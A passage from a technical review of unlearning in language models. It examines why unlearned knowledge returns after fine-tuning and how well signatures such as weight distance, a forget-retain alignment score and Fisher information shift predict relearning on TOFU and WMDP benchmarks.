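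SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), in the last row, trains on all the articles but lets the biology articles update only a reserved set of attention heads and MLP units. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In a smaller experiment on bilingual stories, this set was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each layer. Although the deletion leaves the rest of the network unchanged, the model relearns as slowly as a filtered one. This supports the view that fast relearning depends on stored knowledge, and it counts against a simple version of the distance view, in which most of the weights would have to change to slow relearning. But SGTM works because training has put the knowledge in a known place, which is not true of an ordinary pretrained model.

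*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) kept more of the surrounding knowledge by filtering out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on biology questions. Filtering was still ten times as robust to fine-tuning as an unlearning method. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found similar selectivity in models of protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but did not affect how well they modelled other proteins.

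Each filter removed a whole subject, so none of these controls fully separates a fact from its background. The retrained image classifiers and TOFU models avoid this problem because their training left out only a few hundred pictures or a few invented authors, and they too recovered nothing or almost nothing of what was left out. Stored traces must therefore explain why the unlearned versions of those models relearn quickly, though missing background may well add to the resistance of models like O'Brien's.

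### Slow relearning without missing knowledge

With b = 5, the two-weight model would learn to output −1 as quickly as it learned to output 1, so learning 1 quickly is not evidence that it had stored the answer. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) mathematically construct a model that contains no information about the forgotten labels and yet learns them in a single gradient step. Removal as Deeb and Roger define it, with no information about the answer left in the weights, therefore cannot guarantee slow relearning.

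Rosati and colleagues also tested O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models. They rescaled some weights, which left every output unchanged but altered the effect of each training step. Rescaling the unfiltered model cut its accuracy on held-out questions after fine-tuning from 60.0 to 42.7 per cent, slightly below the filtered model's 45.3, although the rescaling removed no knowledge. Rescaling the filtered model raised its accuracy on the questions used for fine-tuning close to the unfiltered model's. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance of filtered models is an artefact of how the models are parameterised.

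That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, which comes from only three runs of 293 updates each. Fast learning of the training questions also shows little about stored facts. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0 per cent, still 6 points below the unfiltered one. But the experiment does show that slow relearning on a fixed schedule does not prove that knowledge is gone.

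Training can also make a model slower to learn a subject than a model that has never read about it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on a corpus without medical text, interleaving this training with gradient ascent on medical text. At one billion weights, these models needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model pretrained only on the filtered corpus to reach the loss of a model pretrained on unfiltered data. Missing knowledge cannot explain this difference, because the filtered model had not learned the medical material either. Gradient ascent is easy to reverse when a developer applies it after pretraining, so its durability must depend on the state of the weights when it is applied.

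## Which measurements predict fast relearning

A relearning test takes time and computing power, and its result depends on the data the tester chooses. Measuring an unlearned model once and predicting from that how fast it will relearn would be more convenient. A signature is a quantity that researchers measure for this purpose. Each explanation of fast relearning suggests its own signatures. If the weights stay too close to the original, the size of the change should predict relearning speed. If unlearning changes only retrieval, the location of the change should matter more. If fine-tuning repairs whatever its data activate, the direction of the change should predict relearning speed best.

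Siddiqui and colleagues found that distance was the most reliable signature for image classifiers. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Yi Chen, Hanna Hsieh and colleagues used language models to compare distance with a score that measures which weights an edit changes.

### A score for where the edit falls

Fine-tuning moves only the weights that its data activate, so Chen and colleagues infer that an edit should last longest on weights that matter a lot for the forget set and very little for the retain set.

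To find these weights, they run the original model on 128 sequences from each set. Let x_f,j be the average size of the activation at input j on forget data, and x_r,j the same on retain data. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, they compute

    F_ij = |W_ij| · x_f,j / x_r,j       (importance for the forget set)
    R_ij = |W_ij| · x_r,j / x_f,j       (importance for the retain set)
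    D_ij = (change in W_ij during unlearning)²

A tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero. The score is then

    alignment score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine treats each table as one long list of numbers and measures how similar the patterns in two lists are, regardless of scale. A high score means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain set. The paper calls this score the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG).

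If two weights of size 1 have average input activations of 2 and 1 on forget data and 1 and 2 on retain data, then F is (2, 0.5) and R is (0.5, 2). An edit that changes only the first weight has cosines of 0.97 with F and 0.24 with R, so its score is 0.73. An edit that changes both weights equally scores 0, even if it moves the model just as far.

Calculating the score takes about 25 seconds for a model with one billion weights, while the shortest relearning test takes about 30 minutes. The calculation uses the unlearned model's weights but never runs the model, so the score does not show whether the model has forgotten anything.

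### Pruning by the same rule

Chen and colleagues also turned the idea into an unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets chosen weights to zero and does no training. Within each row of an MLP weight matrix, it ranks the weights by

    S_ij = rank(F_ij) − β · rank(R_ij) + λ · rank(|W_ij|)

and removes those with the highest S, by default 3 per cent of the row. The constant β penalises the removal of weights that the retain set needs. The constant λ favours large weights, because zeroing a tiny weight changes little.

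They compared FRP with the standard methods and with Selective Pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons if they respond more to forget data than to retain data. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU, averaged over forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of TOFU's fictional authors. Relearning was one epoch of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together. Utility combines nine measures of performance on other data, and the alignment scores are multiplied by 100.

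| Method | Weight distance | Alignment score | Utility, unlearned | Extraction strength, unlearned | Extraction strength, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | not given | not given | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| GA | 1.36 | 0.002 | 0.384 | 0.120 | 0.497 |
| GradDiff | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 1.51 | 0.002 | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 1.49 | 0.007 | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.755 |
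| Selective Pruning | 191.9 | 0.941 | 0.589 | 0.187 | 0.443 |
| FRP, β = 0.05 | 162.3 | 3.738 | 0.555 | 0.093 | 0.195 |

FRP regained the least of the unlearning methods, though still more than the retrained model. Its utility was about 0.1 lower than that of NPO, RMU and the retrained model. Removing more weights makes the model forget more but also lowers its utility. In Llama-3.2-1B, when the model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, removing 0.5 per cent of the weights left an extraction strength of 0.163 and a utility of 0.544, while removing 10 per cent of the weights reduced them to 0.038 and 0.143.

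The effect of the retain penalty is unclear because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the summary of results for the 1B model, raising β from 0 to 0.15 raises utility from 0.384 to 0.494, as a penalty for harming the retain set should. But in the detailed results, the averages for β = 0.05 are the same as the summary's averages for β = 0, and the appendix recommends keeping β low when utility matters.

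The cost is also visible on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before and after relearning on retain data alone:

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | MMLU, unlearned | Weight distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 | not applicable | not applicable |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 26.3 | 0.185 |
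| Selective Pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 | 464.1 | 3.149 |
| FRP | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 | 443.4 | 9.198 |

The model unlearned with FRP regained no accuracy during relearning, but it lost 12 points on MMLU and still scored far above chance on the cybersecurity questions. On Zephyr-7B, unlearning lowered accuracy on those questions from 44.6 to 34.4 per cent and MMLU from 58.6 to 53.3. Relearning raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 37.6 per cent.

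Chen and colleagues ran controls on TOFU to test whether FRP did well only because it damages the model more or moves its weights further. When they adjusted the strength of FRP and RMU until the two models had similar utility, RMU's extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP's during relearning. They also compared FRP with Selective Pruning at nearly equal weight distances. At distances of 86 and 89, extraction strength rose by 0.173 after Selective Pruning and by 0.079 after FRP. At distances of 120 and 123, it rose by 0.144 and 0.049, respectively.

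This second comparison is the paper's best evidence that distance alone does not determine relearning speed. It is imperfect because FRP's utility was lower in both pairs, by 0.06 and 0.13. FRP also started from a lower extraction strength, which counts in its favour because it had more room to rise.

### How well the score ranks models

A good signature should rank models by how fast they relearn. Chen and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation between each signature and the rise in extraction strength after relearning on the forget and retain sets together. A value of −1 means a higher signature always goes with a smaller rise, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. They used 30 checkpoints from five methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes, and left out models that had collapsed.

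| Checkpoints | Weight distance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B only | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B only | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both models, without FRP (24) | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRP chooses weights by nearly the same rule as the score, so it gets a high score by construction. The last row therefore leaves FRP out, and the score still appears to predict relearning well.

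However, that row does not match the paper's detailed results, which list the distance, score and rise for each checkpoint. Recalculating from those rounded values gives the published −0.10 for distance, but only about −0.30 for the score instead of −0.74. Rounding creates ties among the scores, but even the most favourable way of breaking them gives only about −0.38. The published figure may come from a different set of checkpoints, but the paper's description does not suggest this. It is safer not to rely on the −0.74.

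In the detailed results, six of the 24 checkpoints come from Selective Pruning and score from 0.22 to 1.63. The other 18 score at most 0.016. They come from GradDiff, NPO and RMU, which make dense updates that spread small changes over many weights. Pruned models mostly relearned less than the others, so some correlation would appear even if the signature only separated pruning from training.

Among the 18 dense checkpoints, the score's correlation with the rise in extraction strength is about +0.09, so it barely predicts their order. Distance is worse, at about +0.38, because models that had moved further tended to relearn more. In Llama-3.2-3B with GradDiff, the distance rose from 0.50 to 1.26 as the forget set grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the authors, and the rise in extraction strength grew from 0.17 to 0.53. This is probably partly because the longer unlearning runs pushed extraction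 strength lower, leaving more to regain. Both signatures put the six pruned checkpoints above all the others. Across the 24 checkpoints, the score therefore does better than distance mainly because it is uninformative about the dense methods, where distance is misleading.

In Llama-3.2-3B, relearning raised extraction strength by 0.20 for NPO and by 0.70 for RMU. Average distance cannot explain this difference because it is almost equal for the two methods, at 1.51 for NPO and 1.49 for RMU. The alignment score is 0.002 for NPO and 0.007 for RMU, so it wrongly predicts that RMU will resist relearning better.

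Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score distinguishes selective updates from dense ones much better than it ranks the dense ones. This is a serious limitation because almost all commonly used unlearning methods are dense. The score doesn't help a developer choose between NPO and RMU, for example.

The 30 checkpoints also carry less information than 30 independent ones would, because each method contributed six related checkpoints and all of them come from one benchmark and one family of models. The comparison with other importance measures uses only the 15 checkpoints from the smaller model. On those, the published correlation is −0.92 with the activation-based importance, −0.84 with one based on integrated gradients, −0.79 with one based on curvature, and +0.57 with Fisher information, which has the wrong sign.

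### Noise that looks like unlearning

An edit can move a model's weights a long way without removing any knowledge. Chen and colleagues added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved the weights by a distance of 404, close to FRP's 443. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, and fell to 53.5 after fine-tuning on retain data. The noisy model looks as durable as the FRP-pruned model by weight distance and by accuracy gained in relearning, but it gained no accuracy only because it had nothing to relearn.

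The alignment score handles this better, giving 0.39 for noise and 9.20 for FRP. Noise changes the weights that matter for the forget set and those that matter for the retain set equally, so the two cosines nearly cancel. Without the retain term, noise would score about 38 and FRP about 22. However, noise scores about twice as high as RMU, which scores 0.185 on the same questions, although RMU lowered accuracy by about ten points. Anyone using the score therefore needs to check separately that the model has forgotten something.

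### Relearning speed depends on the data

No single measurement can rank models correctly for every kind of fine-tuning, because the true ranking changes with the data. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on Llama-3.2-3B, with 10 per cent of the authors to forget, RMU lowered extraction strength to 0.034 and NPO lowered it to 0.057. One epoch of fine-tuning on the retain set raised these figures to 0.058 for RMU and 0.085 for NPO. One epoch on the forget set raised them to 0.075 and 0.204, and one epoch on both sets together raised them to 0.810 and 0.396. The two methods look equally durable on retain data alone, but RMU regains more than twice as much as NPO on both sets together.

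Yang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. In their Llama-3.2-3B models, gradient ascent regained more than GradDiff after fine-tuning on part of the forget set, but only half as much as GradDiff after fine-tuning on general instructions.

The argument for the alignment score assumes fine-tuning on retain data alone. Once the data include forget text, the inputs that only forget text activates become active again, and fine-tuning can change their weights. Chen and colleagues chose fine-tuning on both sets as the harder test for their correlations, so their main correlations do not test the case where the argument is strongest.

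The length and method of fine-tuning matter too. In one test on the smaller model, one epoch on both sets raised extraction strength to 0.461 for an RMU model, 0.137 for an NPO model and 0.120 for an FRP model, against 0.068 for the retrained model. After ten epochs the figures were 0.999, 0.820, 0.752 and 0.365, in the same order. FRP therefore slows relearning without preventing it. Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW produced no appreciable relearning in any of the models, so that test would have made every method look durable.

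### Fisher information and curvature

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, proposed a signature that uses gradients. They measure Fisher information, the average squared gradient of each weight, on the same text before and after unlearning. With G_o and G_u for these values in the original and unlearned models, the signature is

    Fisher shift = ‖G_u − G_o‖ / ‖G_o‖ × 100%

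They calculate it separately for the forget set, for related text the model should remember, and for general Wikipedia text. A large shift on general text is a sign that unlearning has damaged the whole model.

One study used 12 methods to unlearn the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material from Llama-3.1-8B, then ran a relearning test on 11 of the resulting models. The rank correlation between the Fisher shift on the forget set and the accuracy regained was 0.65. Larger shifts went with more relearning, which is the opposite of what the distance view predicts.

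The models fell into three groups:

| Methods | Fisher shift on forget set | Fisher shift on general text | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that barely changed the model | at most 0.08% | below 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1 to 7.6% | 0.2 to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| GA, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 2.8 to 14.2% | 11.4 to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The three models in the first row had hardly forgotten anything, so they had almost nothing to relearn. The models in the last row also regained almost nothing, but this was because unlearning had ruined them, as their large shift on general text shows. Measuring this shift therefore helps identify models that resist relearning only because they no longer work.

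The correlation of 0.65 is less informative about models that forgot without collapsing. Ataee and Triantafillou report a somewhat stronger correlation, 0.68, when they exclude the ruined models, but three of the remaining eight are the ones that barely changed. Among the other five, DPO had the largest shift on the forget set, 7.6 per cent, although it had lowered forget accuracy by only 9 per cent of its original value and so had the least to regain. Five models are too few to show whether the shift can rank methods that work. The signature would also be of little use for ranking methods on TOFU, where most of them shifted the Fisher information by close to zero.

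Their results also give no sign that a more targeted edit slows relearning, though the difference in targeting was too small to settle the question. RMU was the only method that changed Fisher information more on the forget set (7.1 per cent) than on related text (6.0 per cent). For Adaptive RMU, the figures were 6.4 and 6.6 per cent. Relearning restored 27.4 points of accuracy after RMU, nearly as much as the 30.2 points after Adaptive RMU.

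Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much the curvature of the loss changed, and found a correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy regained. They rightly do not claim that this change predicts relearning. It was already 22 per cent or more for the models that unlearning had barely changed, so much of it is probably noise in the estimate. It also differs from the quantity in Fan and colleagues' explanation, which is how steep the forgetting loss is around the unlearned model. Fan and colleagues showed that training for flatness slows relearning. This is evidence that flatness matters, but it does not show that measuring flatness can rank models trained in other ways.

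### Connectivity, activations and inhibition

A loss barrier between the original and the unlearned model predicted slower relearning in image classifiers, though less reliably than distance did. Chen and colleagues looked for such barriers in 46 versions of Llama-3.2-1B unlearned on TOFU. They found them only in the four Selective Pruning models, and not in the 42 models from GradDiff, NPO, RMU and FRP. The FRP models resisted relearning better than the Selective Pruning models, so a barrier is not necessary for slower relearning. Barrier size also cannot rank these models, because it is zero for nearly all of them.

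Activation similarity distinguishes ruined models from recoverable ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with 100 unlearning requests, the activations of the model that never recovered had moved more than ten times as far as those of the models that recovered. The gap is so wide that the experiment doesn't show where the boundary lies or which recoverable models relearn faster.

After a single request nearly every model recovered, so a signature had little to predict.

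Xu and colleagues also found that when unlearning had ruined performance on all data, fine-tuning brought back the unlearned knowledge, but three tests that take less compute did not: rounding the weights, adversarial prompts, and five worked examples in the prompt. Recovery after rounding is therefore a warning sign that the weights have barely changed, but a failure to recover is weak evidence of how the model will respond to fine-tuning.

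Added negative influence, the growth of neurons that suppress the answer, is better supported as a predictor of fast relearning by an intervention than by a ranking of methods. Yang and colleagues slowed relearning by penalizing new inhibition, but they did not rank the methods by how much inhibition each added. That would be difficult with their data, because the ranking of the methods by accuracy regained differs between the two models and between the fine-tuning sets.

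The share of change in dominant components has a similar weakness. Xiao and colleagues found similar shares for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. In related measurements by Sondej and colleagues, the standard methods also had similar shares, and only RepSelect, which deliberately avoids the dominant directions, stood out. The share distinguishes methods designed to avoid those directions from the rest, much as the alignment score distinguishes pruning from training, but it has not been shown to rank the standard methods.

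### The signatures compared

Researchers can calculate all but the last of these measurements before relearning begins. All of them require the original model for comparison except flatness, which requires only the unlearned model.

| Signature | What else it needs | Where researchers tested it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Nothing | Image classifiers; Llama-3.2 on TOFU | Large for noise that removes nothing; wrong direction among dense methods on TOFU |
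| Linear connectivity | Performance at points between the two models | Image classifiers; Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU | No barrier for 42 of 46 language models |
| Flatness | Gradients or curvature of the forgetting loss | Zephyr-7B, by training for flatness | Evidence comes from changing flatness, not from ranking existing models |
| Activation similarity | Activations on forget and retain text | Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B | Identifies ruined models but does not rank the recoverable ones |
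| Added negative influence | Gradients on questions with known answers | Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B | Can grow just because the model is less sure of an answer; no ranking test |
| Share of change in dominant components | Activations on the forget set | Llama-3.1-8B | Similar for the standard methods |
| Alignment score | Activations on a small sample of forget and retain text | Llama-3.2 on TOFU; Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP | Cannot rank dense methods; ranks NPO and RMU the wrong way round |
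| Fisher shift | Gradients on forget, related and general text | Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP | Few models that forgot without collapsing; near zero on TOFU |
| Recovery ratio | A model that has already relearned | Llama-3.1-8B | Comes too late to predict anything |

The table mixes two kinds of evidence. For distance, connectivity, the alignment score and the Fisher shift, researchers compared the signature with later relearning across several methods. For flatness, inhibition and dominant components, the main evidence is that changing the quantity during unlearning also changed how much the model relearned. The second kind is stronger evidence about causes, because a correlation across methods may reflect some other difference between them. But it does not show that the quantity varies enough among ordinary methods to predict which will lead to faster relearning.

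### Measurements that need the relearned model

Xiao and colleagues' recovery ratio depends on the activations of the relearned model, so a developer can calculate it only after running the relearning test. The same is true of the gain in accuracy or extraction strength, and of any activation distance measured after relearning. These quantities describe how relearning works, and they are the outcomes a signature has to predict.

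The formula that Xiao and colleagues derived for this ratio could in principle predict recovery. For a given number of relearning steps, it requires only the variance along each component, which can be measured before relearning, and the constant c, which could come from a relearning test on one model. A researcher could then multiply each component's share of the change by its expected recovery and add up the results.

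Suppose the formula gives a recovery of 0.95 for the dominant components and 0.03 for the minor ones. A method that puts 80 per cent of its change in the dominant components would have an expected recovery of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 0.77. A method that puts 10 per cent there would have an expected recovery of about 0.12. These forecasts would rely on the formula's assumptions and require c to be the same for different unlearning methods. They would also predict only how far the activations return, and a small movement along a minor component might affect an answer more than a large one along a dominant component. Xiao and colleagues use the formula to explain recovery along components within a model. Comparing such forecasts with measured relearning across NPO, RMU and GradDiff would test whether the formula can also rank methods.
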